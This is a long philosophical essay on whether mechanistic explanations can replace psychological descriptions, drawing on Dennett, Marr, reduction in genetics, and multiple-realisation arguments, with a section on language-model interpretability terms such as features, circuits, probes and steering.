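# Whether mechanistic accounts of a system can replace psychological descriptions of its behaviour

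## What are mechanistic and psychological descriptions, and what would it mean for one to replace the other?

A mechanistic account explains a system's behaviour by describing its parts, what they do and how they fit together. A psychological description explains behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions, traits or emotions, and using one doesn't require any claim about consciousness. Philosophers have long argued over whether a good enough mechanistic account would make psychological descriptions unnecessary. For most of that time the argument was about human brains, and it stayed rather hypothetical because nobody had a full mechanistic account of a brain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the argument less hypothetical.

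Suppose a chess program has just pushed a pawn to shield its king, and someone asks why. An electrical engineer could answer that certain transistors switched, which set certain voltages, which changed the display. The programmer could describe the search procedure. The program goes through its legal moves, the possible replies to each, and so on to some depth. It scores the position at the end of every line, then works back to the move with the best guaranteed score, assuming the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. A very simple scoring formula would be S = M − wE, where M is the program's advantage in pieces, E measures how exposed its king is, and w is a positive number that the programmer chose. The opponent would say that the program saw the attack coming and wants to protect its king.

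### Dennett's stances and Marr's levels

The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of psychological description on the example of a chess computer. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting the computer's next move. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the design stance ignores what the machine is made of and relies on what its parts are for, assuming that each works as designed. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent with information and goals, and asks what such an agent would do.

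The engineer's answer about the circuit belongs to the design stance, since Dennett counts predictions in terms of "transistors and switches" as design-stance predictions. A transistor on a wiring diagram is a component with a task, and a prediction that relies on the diagram holds only while the component performs that task. The physical stance is most useful when something breaks, for instance when flood water gets into the case. The search answer also belongs to the design stance, but at a different level of abstraction. Mechanistic accounts can likewise describe voltages, switches or subroutines, and need not go down to physics.

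Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, explained how the intentional stance works. The predictor decides to treat the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. In his example, a chess computer declines to take a knight because it "knows" that the capture would lead to the loss of its rook, which it does not want.

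The stances differ greatly in how much work they take. In 1971, Dennett thought that predicting the chess computer's moves from its physical state was possible in principle but would be "a pointless and herculean labor". Even the design stance was by then impractical for the best programs, which had become too complex for their own designers to predict. An opponent therefore had to predict the computer's move by asking what the best move would be. Dennett admitted that such predictions are precarious, because they fail when the program has a weakness or when the person predicting plays worse than the machine. He regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic. The intentional stance suits an opponent, the design stance suits someone redesigning the program, and the physical stance suits someone repairing the computer.

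Over the decade, he made stronger claims about what this success proves. In 1971 he wrote that calling a system intentional does not mean that it really has beliefs, and that someone who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" will make the same predictions. By 1981 he held that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. The chess example supports the earlier claim well enough, but it does not show that believing is nothing more than being predictable in this way, which the later claim requires.

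David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, divided descriptions differently, into three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) summarises the computational level as concerning the abstract problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, the algorithmic level as concerning the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level as concerning how a physical device realises them. For an adding machine, the fact that it adds belongs to the computational level, the choice between Arabic, Roman and binary numerals to the algorithmic level, and the wheels or chips to the implementation level. For the chess program, the computational level would specify a function from positions to good moves, the algorithmic level the search, and the implementation level the circuits.

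Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, or different questions about one mechanism. The levels do not rank things by size, from small parts up to wholes. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr had four levels, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms before considering hardware.

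Readers often equate Marr's computational level with Dennett's intentional level. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, report that Dennett did so himself and thought Marr's name for the level misleading. They think he was wrong to equate the two, and Marr's own example of the retina supports them. Marr held that, at the computational level, the retina computes ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the array of light intensities falling on the eye, G is a Gaussian filter that blurs it, and ∇² takes a second derivative. The result crosses zero wherever the intensity changes sharply. The formula contains no beliefs or desires. On their account, the philosopher Frances Egan goes further and holds that the computational level is purely mathematical. In her view, that the numbers stand for light is a gloss theorists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they set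 out to explain. Shagrir and Bechtel think she leaves out half of what Marr wanted, which was also to explain *why* the system computes this function. That explanation depends on the surroundings, where sharp changes in reflected light often fall along the edges of objects.

With that half restored, the computational level comes closer to the intentional stance, because both depend on what would suit the task. But to predict the chess program as an agent, the opponent has to consider what information the program has, including any misinformation, and what its goal is. A function from positions to good moves includes neither. Dennett and Marr also divide the lower levels differently, since Dennett's design stance covers both the search and the wiring diagram, which Marr assigns to separate levels.

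### Supervenience

Everyone in this dispute can accept that beliefs depend on machinery. Philosophers say that one level *supervenes* on another when there can be no difference at the higher level without some difference at the lower. If two copies of the chess program are in the same physical state and connected to the same board in the same game, then either both are guarding their king or neither is.

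The lower-level facts have to include enough of the system for this to hold. *Marr's Three Levels* gives an example. A processor stores the contents of a register at a certain address in memory. This action sets the carry digit of an addition at one place in a program and adds a letter to a line of text at another. Someone who looked only at the action could not tell which it was doing, because its role depends on the program around it.

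Both sides can accept supervenience because it doesn't settle what explains the program's behaviour. It guarantees that every difference in what the program is "trying" to do comes with some physical difference, but it doesn't identify which physical differences matter. Many voltages in the machine change when the opponent slides a bishop towards the king, and many also change when the machine's clock advances a minute. Only the bishop's move helps to explain the pawn move, and picking it out requires a description that includes bishops and threats, or at least a search procedure that represents them. Supervenience also runs in only one direction, so a physical difference need not change what the program is trying to do. The same program on another maker's chips has different circuits but plays the same moves. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisation and have used it to argue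 against reducing psychology.

### Three things that "replace" can mean

*Elimination* is the strongest form of replacement. On this view, psychological terms refer to nothing, and people should drop them, as chemists dropped phlogiston. The program does not want to protect its king, and the opponent who says it does is wrong, even if the description is useful.

*Reduction* replaces psychological descriptions by deriving them from mechanistic ones. It assumes that psychological terms refer to something that can be specified in mechanistic terms. For example, the formula S = M − wE suggests that the program "wants to protect its king" if w is greater than zero and its search picks the move with the highest score. If the programmer tests this definition by setting w to zero, the program will still defend its king against many attacks, because checkmate loses the game and the search scores a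 lost game as the worst possible result. The definition now has to cover two routes to the same behaviour, and it will need more for programs that score positions in some other way. A definition is even harder to write for Dennett's example of a program that tends to bring its queen out early, although no line of its code mentions such a policy. Whether a long list of alternatives still counts as a reduction is disputed.

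*Practical substitution* requires the mechanistic account to predict behaviour and guide intervention at least as well as the psychological one, with an amount of effort its users can manage. Whether it succeeds therefore depends on the user. The opponent at the board cannot carry out the search in her head, so the substitution fails for her, but a programmer can run a copy of the program on a laptop and read off the next move without having to attribute wants to it.

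Elimination and reduction cannot both be right about the same term, but whether a mechanistic description can replace a psychological one in practice is a separate question. Suppose the reduction succeeds, and "wants to protect its king" has an exact translation into search terms. Elimination is then false for this program, since the term refers to something, but the translation doesn't help the opponent at the board. Now suppose the laptop copy predicts every move. That is about as good as substitution gets, at least for prediction, but it doesn't show whether "wants" refers to anything or can be defined. An eliminativist could still talk about what the program wants simply because it helps her win.

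Dennett used a thought experiment in *The intentional stance* to distinguish substitution from elimination. He imagined Martians who could predict the whole future of the human race from physics without ever treating anyone as having beliefs. Dennett argued that they would still miss something objective, because some patterns in human behaviour are visible only from the intentional stance. *Real Patterns* compares such abstractions with centres of gravity, which are accepted because they are useful in science. An eliminativist can grant that the patterns exist but deny that they are beliefs, so the thought experiment does not refute eliminativism. It does show that perfect prediction from physics would not be enough to prove eliminativism right.

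### Language models and the vocabulary for their insides

A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetical operations. Its basic task is next-token prediction. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes afresh for each input. During *pre-training*, developers first adjust the weights until the model predicts tokens well across an enormous body of text. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, for example by reinforcing the kinds of answer that people rate highly.

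A system's training task alone can explain some of its behaviour. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so the figures are out of date, but the example is still useful because the explanation involves neither a circuit nor a belief. It is an explanation at Marr's computational level, and another sign that this level is distinct from psychological description.

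Researchers have their own vocabulary for the inside of a model. A *feature* is a pattern of activations, often a direction in the space of possible activations, that they take to represent something. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes means the pattern inside the network and sometimes the thing that the pattern represents, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Features seldom correspond to single neurons. The leading hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

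A *circuit* is a set of connected components that carry out a computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses the example of induction heads, which help a model continue "ABABA" with "B". Some components locate an earlier "A", and others copy the token that came after it. Ku and colleagues place circuits at Marr's implementation level, alongside neurons in a brain. But "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed" reads like a step in an algorithm, so this circuit could equally be placed one level higher, at Marr's algorithmic level.

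A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A probe's success can be misleading. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probes, without proper controls, appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Even when the activations do contain the information, the model may not use it. Researchers can test for use more directly by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, and checking whether the behaviour changes.

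This line of work is called mechanistic interpretability, a term that Saphra and Wiegreffe found used in four ways. In the narrow technical use, research is mechanistic only if it uncovers causal mechanisms inside the network that lead from input to output. The broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One covers work by a particular community that grew up around AI safety, and the other covers all interpretability research. The narrow technical use is the relevant one for the question of replacement, since a probe can show that information is present without explaining anything the model does.

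Williams and colleagues define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, and they argue that no level of description, including the lowest, is more mechanistic than the others. If they are right, a mechanistic account of a language model may describe features that represent cities or sentiments, and it would resemble a psychological description much more than a table of weights does.

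Language models are an unusual test case because researchers can record every activation in a model, change any of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a living brain. Ku and colleagues note, however, that many of the leading models' weights are unavailable outside the companies that made them, so outsiders can often study only behaviour. People who use these models routinely say that a model misunderstood them, was trying to please them or lied, and researchers with full access talk in the same way. One open problem that Williams and colleagues take from the field's literature is how to detect deceptive behaviour from a model's internals. They observe that this requires saying what deception is and whether a model has the states needed to deceive. A researcher looking for the mechanism of deception begins with a psychological word and needs some psychological standard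 to judge whether she has found it.

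## Why does biology not reduce to physics?

Almost all biologists accept that organisms consist of molecules obeying the laws of physics, but they still need terms such as "gene", "heart" and "predator". Philosophers who defend psychological descriptions often cite this as a precedent. They argue that psychology could still be needed alongside a complete neuroscience, just as biology could be alongside a complete physics.

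The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of reduction. Ontological reduction is the claim that each organism is nothing but molecules and their interactions. Methodological reduction is the advice to investigate organisms at the lowest possible level. Epistemic reduction is the claim that biologists' higher-level knowledge follows from, or can be explained by, knowledge of a lower level. Nearly everyone accepts a modest version of the ontological claim, that every particular biological process is also a particular physical and chemical process. The debate is mostly about epistemic reduction.

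(Interpretability researchers also contrast "biology" with "physics", but they mean two styles of research on language models. In their usage "biology" is the cataloguing of features and circuits, and "physics" is the search for a few general laws, much as thermodynamics describes a gas by its pressure and temperature. That is a different comparison.)

### Nagel's model

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of reduction in 1961, in which one theory reduces to another if its laws can be derived from the other's laws. If the higher-level laws contain words that the lower-level theory lacks, the derivation needs extra premises, called bridge principles or bridge laws, to connect the two vocabularies.

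The usual example of reduction is a gas in a box. Kinetic theory treats the gas as N tiny molecules that move freely and exert forces on each other only when they collide. It follows that PV = ⅔NK, where P is the pressure, V the volume and K the average kinetic energy of a molecule. This equation doesn't include temperature, so the reduction also needs a bridge principle, K = (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substituting for K gives PV = NkT, the ideal gas law.

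Real gas molecules take up space and attract one another, so the derivation works only with some idealisation. Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and All That*, allowed for this by asking only whether biology contains anything sufficiently like the gas case. He looked for it in genetics, where the prospects seemed best. Classical genetics, which grew out of the breeding experiments of Gregor Mendel and, later, Thomas Hunt Morgan, explains how traits are distributed over generations. Molecular genetics grew out of James Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953. Genetics tests only one step of the reduction that some reductionists hoped to carry out one science at a time, from the social sciences through biology and chemistry to microphysics.

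Nagel's model sets three conditions for reducing classical genetics to molecular biology. Classical genetics must have general laws to derive. Bridge principles must link terms such as "gene" and "dominant" to molecular terms. The derivation must also explain why the laws hold. Kitcher argued that genetics meets none of these conditions.

### Mendel's law and the definition of a gene

Mendel's second law is the best candidate for a biological law. Suppose a plant carries two versions of one gene, A and a, and two versions of another, B and b. Each of its gametes (egg or sperm cells) receives one version of each gene. According to the law, the combinations AB, Ab, aB and ab each have a probability of ¼. The law fails for genes that lie close together on one chromosome, because these tend to be inherited together, but a reductionist could restrict it to genes on different chromosome pairs.

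Kitcher objected that geneticists had stopped needing the law, not that it had exceptions. Once they knew that genes lie on chromosomes, they could calculate the frequencies from how chromosomes behave, including for genes on the same chromosome, which the restricted law does not cover. In his view, classical genetics is a family of reasoning patterns. The geneticist proposes which genes are involved, where they sit and what they do, works out the expected offspring, and compares them with the actual ones. This part of the history doesn't obviously help psychology, because knowing about chromosomes, a mechanism underlying Mendel's ratios, made a higher-level law redundant in practice.

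His case against bridge principles is stronger. Most genes are stretches of DNA, so a molecular definition would have to specify which stretches. Length can't distinguish them, because genes vary in length and other stretches can be just as long. The chemical signals that mark where a cell starts and stops copying DNA into RNA can't either, because cells don't copy every gene into RNA. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, one regulatory stretch is a docking site where a molecule attaches and blocks the copying of neighbouring genes. A reductionist could instead define genes by listing the molecular structure of every gene that has ever existed, but laws about genes also cover genes that could have arisen and didn't, and the list would leave those out.

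The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Kenneth Schaffner, the main defender of Nagel's model in biology, tried to define "dominant" in molecular terms. One version of a gene is dominant over another if an organism with one copy of each has the same trait as an organism with two copies of the dominant version. Schaffner's translation is roughly that two copies of DNA sequence α produce one protein, two copies of β produce another, and one copy of each produces the protein that α produces. This shows how a single case of dominance could arise, but other cases involve other molecular mechanisms, and a definition of dominance would have to cover them all. The same difficulty arose with "wants to protect its king", and Jerry Fodor's "Special Sciences" turned it into a general argument.

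### Why genes assort independently

Kitcher then granted the reductionist both the laws and the definitions, and asked whether a molecular derivation would explain anything.

Before a cell divides to form gametes, its chromosomes line up in pairs, with one member of each pair from each parent. The pairs then separate, and each gamete receives one chromosome from every pair. Which chromosome it receives from one pair does not affect which it receives from another. If the alleles A and a are on one pair and B and b are on another, a gamete has a ½ chance of receiving A and a ½ chance of receiving B, so its chance of receiving both is ½ × ½ = ¼. The same calculation gives ¼ for each of the other three combinations. This explains Mendel's ratios without mentioning what chromosomes are made of.

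We can then ask why the pairs separate independently. They do so because the cell's machinery for pulling them apart doesn't steer all the chromosomes from one parent to the same side. The chemistry begins to matter when we ask how that machinery forms. Kitcher argues that the chemistry answers this later question, but would obscure the relevant fact with detail if we added it to the answer to the original one.

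He also answered the objection that the detail is confusing only because human brains are limited. Cell division belongs to a general kind of process in which some force joins things in pairs and then pulls them apart, sending the two members of each pair to different places. Any process of this kind gives similar odds. The members of a pair could bond directly or through many helper molecules, and electromagnetism or gravity could separate them. Molecular descriptions of these processes share nothing that would identify them as one kind. A molecular derivation therefore can't show any reader, however clever, that the ratios arise because cell division is a process of this kind.

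This is a good argument, but people want more from an explanation than generality. Kitcher mentions that chromosomes from different pairs sometimes fail to separate independently, for reasons that biologists did not understand well in 1984. The pairing-and-separation account predicts that the ratios will change when this happens, but it doesn't explain why it happens. To find out, a biologist has to look at the machinery more closely.

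### Anderson's argument from physics

The physicist Philip Anderson had reached a related conclusion a decade earlier in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including minds and bodies, but rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who has those laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe. He wrote that "psychology is not applied biology," and neither is biology applied chemistry. In his view, each level of complexity brings new properties, and research into them is as fundamental as any other.

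His simplest example is the ammonia molecule, which chemists describe as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively, so the pyramid has a negative end and a positive end. Yet the relevant laws of physics do not distinguish left from right, and they imply that no unchanging state of a molecule can be lopsided in this way. Both descriptions are right, because the nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens and back about 30 billion times a second, and the only unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image.

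Heavier molecules flip more slowly. Anderson says hydrogen phosphide flips at a tenth of ammonia's rate, and nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, does not flip. The laws governing sugar are still symmetric, but a chemist can no longer use that symmetry to predict the molecule's shape. Physicists call this *broken symmetry*, and Anderson thought it the clearest case of a difference in quantity becoming a difference in kind. He challenged his readers to predict even ammonia's flipping from quantum mechanics without first assuming the pyramid shape that chemists use.

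Anderson's most striking evidence is that physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the flow of electric current without resistance, after they had every law they needed. The delay shows that they also had to find the right concepts for very large numbers of particles. Since they did eventually explain it, the delay doesn't show that superconductivity is underivable. Anderson thought that building up from the parts is "all but impossible", whereas taking a system apart is often fruitful. One of his examples of a fruitful analysis was "the reduction of genetics to biochemistry and biophysics", which Kitcher says has not happened. They don't disagree much about the biology, because Anderson was praising explanation by parts, while Kitcher was denying that anyone could derive one theory from the other. Anderson also warned that there may be no useful parallel between his physical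 examples and truly complex biological or cultural ones.

### Hearts, wings and predators

Many biological categories are functional, which makes reduction harder than it was for gases. Things belong to these categories because of what they do or what they are for. A bird's wing, for example, is a feathered forelimb, a bat's is skin stretched over long fingers, and an insect's is a thin sheet of cuticle. Spiders, sharks and owls are all predators because of how they get food from other animals, and nobody could discover that from a sample of their tissue.

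Role alone doesn't quite define these categories either. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, since animals whose hearts pumped better tended to leave more offspring. A heart with a fatal defect is still a heart, although it can't pump properly. Rosenberg (2001) therefore defines members of functional kinds by their history, as products of random variation and natural selection. Sober (2006), in *Conceptual Issues in Evolutionary Biology*, gives the example of nipples, which selection favoured in females. Males have them too because both sexes develop in the same way, but in males they have no evolutionary function.

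Natural selection favours a trait for its effects, whatever it is made of. If two materials do the job equally well, either may spread, so biologists should expect things with the same function to differ in composition. Whether something is a gene may also depend on its history. Kitcher imagines atoms coming together by chance in the arrangement of a fruit-fly gene. If the result is not a gene, as he suspects some people will say, then two things can be identical atom for atom even though only one is a gene. Biological facts would still supervene on physical facts, but the physical facts would have to include the past.

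However, the line between functional and molecular biology isn't sharp. Rosenberg points out that selection acts on large molecules too, so some molecular kinds are functional. The DNA sequences that start and stop copying, for example, are named for what they do. Even a complete derivation of classical genetics from molecular genetics would leave some functional terms still to be reduced to physics.

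### The case for reduction

Any account of explanation has to accommodate the successes of molecular biology. Classical geneticists assumed that genes could copy themselves without knowing how. Mutant genes made this more puzzling. Hermann Muller thought of them as damaged molecules (X-rays produced many of them), yet they copied themselves as well as healthy genes did. Watson and Crick's model of DNA solved the puzzle. The two strands unwind, and each serves as a template for a new partner. Damage that adds, removes or swaps a base changes the sequence without stopping the copying.

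Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example of a molecular account explaining a pattern of inheritance that classical geneticists could only state. A change to one letter of a gene changes one amino acid in two of the four chains that make up haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. When the altered molecules give up their oxygen, they join into long fibres. The fibres make red blood cells stiff and misshapen, and the cells can then block narrow vessels. A person with one normal copy of the gene has enough normal haemoglobin to delay the fibres, and so stays healthy.

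Kitcher accepted all this but thought the example unusual. A red blood cell is little more than a sack of haemoglobin, so the explanation can skip the development of the organism, which usually has to be included. In one of his examples, a mutation affecting a limb produces a faulty protein, which changes the shape of some cells in the embryo. Cells that normally touch no longer do, so a chemical signal doesn't reach its target, certain genes stay switched off, and the limb grows abnormally. The gap between the cells explains why the genes are inactive, so a fact about tissue explains a fact about genes, even though the explanation started from a gene.

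C. Kenneth Waters defended a kind of reduction that doesn't need Nagel's laws. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, classical and molecular geneticists rely on the same principle, that differences in genes cause differences in traits. Genes have matching causal roles in both sciences, and molecular biologists explain how genes perform those roles. Sahotra Sarkar added that the chromosome-level account never fully explained how and why paired chromosomes exchange material, and that molecular biologists supplied the missing explanation. This is an effective reply to Kitcher, because it shows that molecular detail matters to one of the main problems of classical genetics, the arrangement of genes along a chromosome. Exchanges between chromosomes determine how often neighbouring genes are separated. But Waters and Sarkar defend explaining particular facts and principles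 by lower-level mechanisms, which is weaker than deriving a whole theory and leaves the higher-level vocabulary in use.

Alexander Rosenberg disputed the idea that levels of explanation are part of nature. According to *Reduction and instrumentalism in genetics* (1992), he argued that Kitcher had shown reduction to be impossible only for creatures with our intellectual limits, and that this supports instrumentalism, the view that biological theories are useful tools and need not describe how nature is organised. Kitcher meant to block this conclusion by arguing that a being who could track every molecule would still need to see what cell division has in common with other pairing-and-separation processes. Otherwise it would miss a pattern, much as Dennett's Martians would miss the patterns visible from the intentional stance.

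Such a being could presumably notice the common pattern, but it would then be using Kitcher's concept and not a molecular one. Rosenberg could answer that grouping cases together matters only to those who can't keep every case in mind. The disagreement is therefore about what an explanation should do. Human limits may be the whole reason for having several levels if an explanation should only show what made a particular event happen, but not if it should show what different cases have in common. Rosenberg later took a position close to the first of these views. He held that explanation requires strict laws, that natural selection is the only candidate for one in biology, and that only molecular explanations show why an outcome was necessary. This standard is severe, since it would demote the chromosome account of Mendel's ratios, which is about as good an explanation as biology has.

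### Impossible, infeasible or unilluminating

People who say that biology "can't" be derived from physics may mean different things. Nothing in Kitcher or Anderson shows that a physicist with unlimited computing power and a complete description of a pea plant and its surroundings would be unable to predict the plant's gametes, or at least their probabilities. If organisms are nothing but molecules, some total arrangement of molecules determines every biological fact about the plant. The plausible, narrower claim is that nobody can define a type such as "gene" or "wing" by molecular structure alone.

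The claim that the derivation is infeasible is much easier to defend. The same molecular pathway can have different effects in different kinds of cell, so a strict deduction needs a molecular description of the whole context, which nobody has and perhaps nobody ever will have. But better instruments and faster computers could make the derivation feasible. They would not undermine Kitcher's claim that it would be unilluminating, because the molecular story would still omit what the different cases share.

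In the previous section's terms, a molecular account cannot practically substitute for a biological one while producing it remains infeasible, and biology does not reduce to physics because biological terms lack molecular definitions. Neither obstacle rules out elimination, since chemists eliminated phlogiston even though it has no definition in modern chemistry.

### What follows for psychology

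Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions about psychology from the failure to reduce classical genetics. Waters (1990), in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*, notes that Patricia Churchland compared the alleged elimination of the classical gene with the coming elimination of today's psychology by neuroscience. Patricia Kitcher took the same failure to show that psychology would keep its autonomy. The failure is compatible with both conclusions.

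In his Nobel lecture, as The Philosophers' Magazine recounts, Morgan said that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or fictitious, and that the answer made no difference to their experiments. They were right to carry on, and molecular biologists later found that most genes are stretches of DNA. The term "gene" survived and became more precise, even though nobody can define a gene by its structure. This is decent support for a modest view of psychology. If no one can translate "believes" into terms that describe neurons, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs or that explanations citing them are inferior. Several levels of description can each explain something that the others leave out.

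Biology's irreducibility to physics is much weaker support for the view that psychologists can ignore mechanisms. Kitcher's chromosomes are parts that work together in an organised way, so his preferred explanation is itself mechanistic, though less detailed than the molecular account it improves on. Biologists also move between levels within a single explanation, as in the case of the limb, and they correct higher-level claims when molecular evidence shows them to be wrong. Morgan did not need to know what genes were, but confidence that they were real grew as biologists located them on chromosomes and then in DNA. Beliefs and desires have no comparably settled counterpart in the brain. Some philosophers regard psychological explanations as incomplete sketches of mechanisms, and for those explanations most of the work of finding the underlying parts, as biologists did for the gene, is still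 to be done.

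## Does it matter that one psychological state can be built in many ways?

The best-known argument against reducing psychology is that physically different systems can be in the same psychological state, so perhaps no physical definition covers every case of pain or belief, just as no molecular definition covers every gene. Hilary Putnam made this argument in *Psychological Predicates* (1967) against the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. On that theory, pain might be the firing of certain nerve fibres. Putnam thought an octopus could be hungry or in pain even though its brain is very unlike a human's. Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to every science above physics.

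Put together, their argument has five steps:

1. Physically different systems can be in the same psychological state.
2. The only physical description that fits all of them is therefore a list: the system is in state A₁, or A₂, or A₃, and so on.
3. Reducing a psychological law to physics requires bridge laws, which match each psychological term with a kind that physical laws mention.
4. A list of unlike physical states is not such a kind.
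5. So psychological laws do not reduce to physical laws.

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same official value but one contains more silver, people spend the one with less silver and keep the other. Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics. But one buyer hands over a string of wampum (shell beads), another hands over dollar bills, and another signs a cheque. A physical description that fitted all these events would be "wildly disjunctive", meaning a long string of "or"s, and no law of physics is about anything of that sort. A list of every actual exchange would not be a law of nature either, because it would leave out exchanges that could have happened but didn't.

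Fodor used the name *token physicalism* for the claim that every particular event is a physical event. Nearly everyone accepts this claim in biology. Reductionism adds that every *kind* of event in a science such as psychology or economics matches a kind in physics. Token physicalism can be true even if reductionism is false, so someone can reject souls and vital forces without expecting psychology to reduce to neurology.

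Fodor did not think his argument was conclusive, because it depends on empirical facts. Psychological and neurological kinds might happen to match, although in 1974 there was firm evidence only for very coarse matches. He thought computers made a lawful match especially unlikely, because if a machine can share an organism's psychology, some things fit the psychological description without having any neurology. He remarked that progress in computer simulation could therefore undermine the classical ideal of a unified science.

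The weakest step is the claim that a list can't do the job. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, wrote out the derivation that Fodor rejects. Let P be pain and Q be trying to get away from its cause:

- If A₁ then B₁, if A₂ then B₂, and so on for each physical realisation.
- P occurs if and only if A₁ or A₂ or … occurs.
- Q occurs if and only if B₁ or B₂ or … occurs.
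- Therefore, if P then Q.

The conclusion follows, and Fodor doesn't deny the premises. He objects that the statements containing lists aren't laws, so they can't explain why "if P then Q" is one. Sober didn't see why not, since the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C is also a kind of list, covering 101°C, 102°C and so on. Fodor's defenders can answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas people and octopuses may avoid injury by quite different processes. That difference is real, but it isn't clear why it should stop the derivation from explaining anything. Multiple realisation is therefore a stronger argument against translating "pain" neatly into physical terms than against deriving psychological laws case by case.

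### The square peg and the round hole

Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) moved the argument from laws to single events. In Sober's version of the example, a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. The peg's face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, so if peg and board are rigid, it can't fit through a one-inch circle. Someone with enough computing power could instead calculate the path of every particle in the wood and get the same result. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. The geometrical explanation also covers pegs made of steel or ice, and it would still hold if the particles were arranged slightly differently.

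Sober replied that explaining too much is different from not explaining. It is a mistake to say the peg fits because it is green, since its colour has no effect on whether it fits. The particles do affect this, because their arrangement makes the peg square and rigid.

He also gave a case in which the detail is worth having. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two harmful ingredients, A₁ or A₂, found nowhere else. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of lung cancer that they bring, the chance for smokers in general is

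p = p₁ × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + p₂ × Pr(A₂ | smoking).

Suppose, with invented figures, that p₁ is 20%, p₂ is 5%, and half of all smokers inhale A₁ while the other half inhale A₂. If we know only that a patient smoked, we would estimate her cancer risk at 12.5%, but if we also know that she inhaled A₁, the estimate rises to 20%. The ingredients might also tend to cause different tumours that need different treatments. An oncologist who ignored these differences because "smoking" is the more general explanation would treat patients badly.

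Sober concluded that general explanations have breadth and detailed ones have depth, and that preferring one to the other is a matter of taste. The choice is less arbitrary than "taste" suggests, because it depends on what one needs to know. A carpenter choosing a peg for another board needs to know the peg's shape, but to find out why a peg split, the carpenter needs to know about the wood. Sober's main point still holds, because neither kind of explanation is better for every purpose.

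A better reply for Putnam's side is the one Kitcher gave about cell division, that the particle account leaves out what a wooden peg and a steel peg have in common. Sober considered a version of this reply and partly agreed. "Pineapple or prime number" does not describe anything that pineapples and prime numbers share, and a list of physical states might not describe what those states share either. He answered that describing a pattern differs from explaining it, so physics might still explain everything that psychology explains. But this concedes quite a lot about replacement. If people need psychological terms to state a pattern, they can't stop using them merely because physicists can explain each instance of it.

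He also rejected a common argument that if psychology can be reduced to physics, it can be eliminated. Scientists choose between hypotheses when the hypotheses compete, but "smoking caused this cancer" and "ingredient A₁ caused this cancer" don't compete, since both can be true and supported by the evidence. Likewise, a complete physics would not by itself be a reason to discard a well-supported psychological explanation.

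### Kim's jade

Jaegwon Kim used multiple realisation to argue against its defenders. His example in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) is jade, which can be either of two minerals with different chemical compositions, jadeite or nephrite. Suppose a geologist examines a thousand pieces of jade, finds that they are all green, and then learns that every piece was jadeite. She has no good evidence about the colour of nephrite. Philosophers call a generalisation *projectible* if the observed cases support it for unobserved ones. "Jade is green" isn't projectible, because jade is two different minerals.

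Kim argued that if pain in humans and pain in octopuses are as physically different as Putnam supposed, then experiments on humans provide little evidence about octopuses, and "pain" is no more useful in a scientific law than "jade". If the results do carry over, the two creatures presumably share some relevant physical feature, and a reductionist can identify pain with that. Kim was willing to accept that human psychology could reduce to human neurology and octopus psychology to octopus neurology, with no general science of pain above them. Temperature is a precedent, since it takes a different physical form in a gas and in a solid, yet few people conclude that physicists have failed to reduce it.

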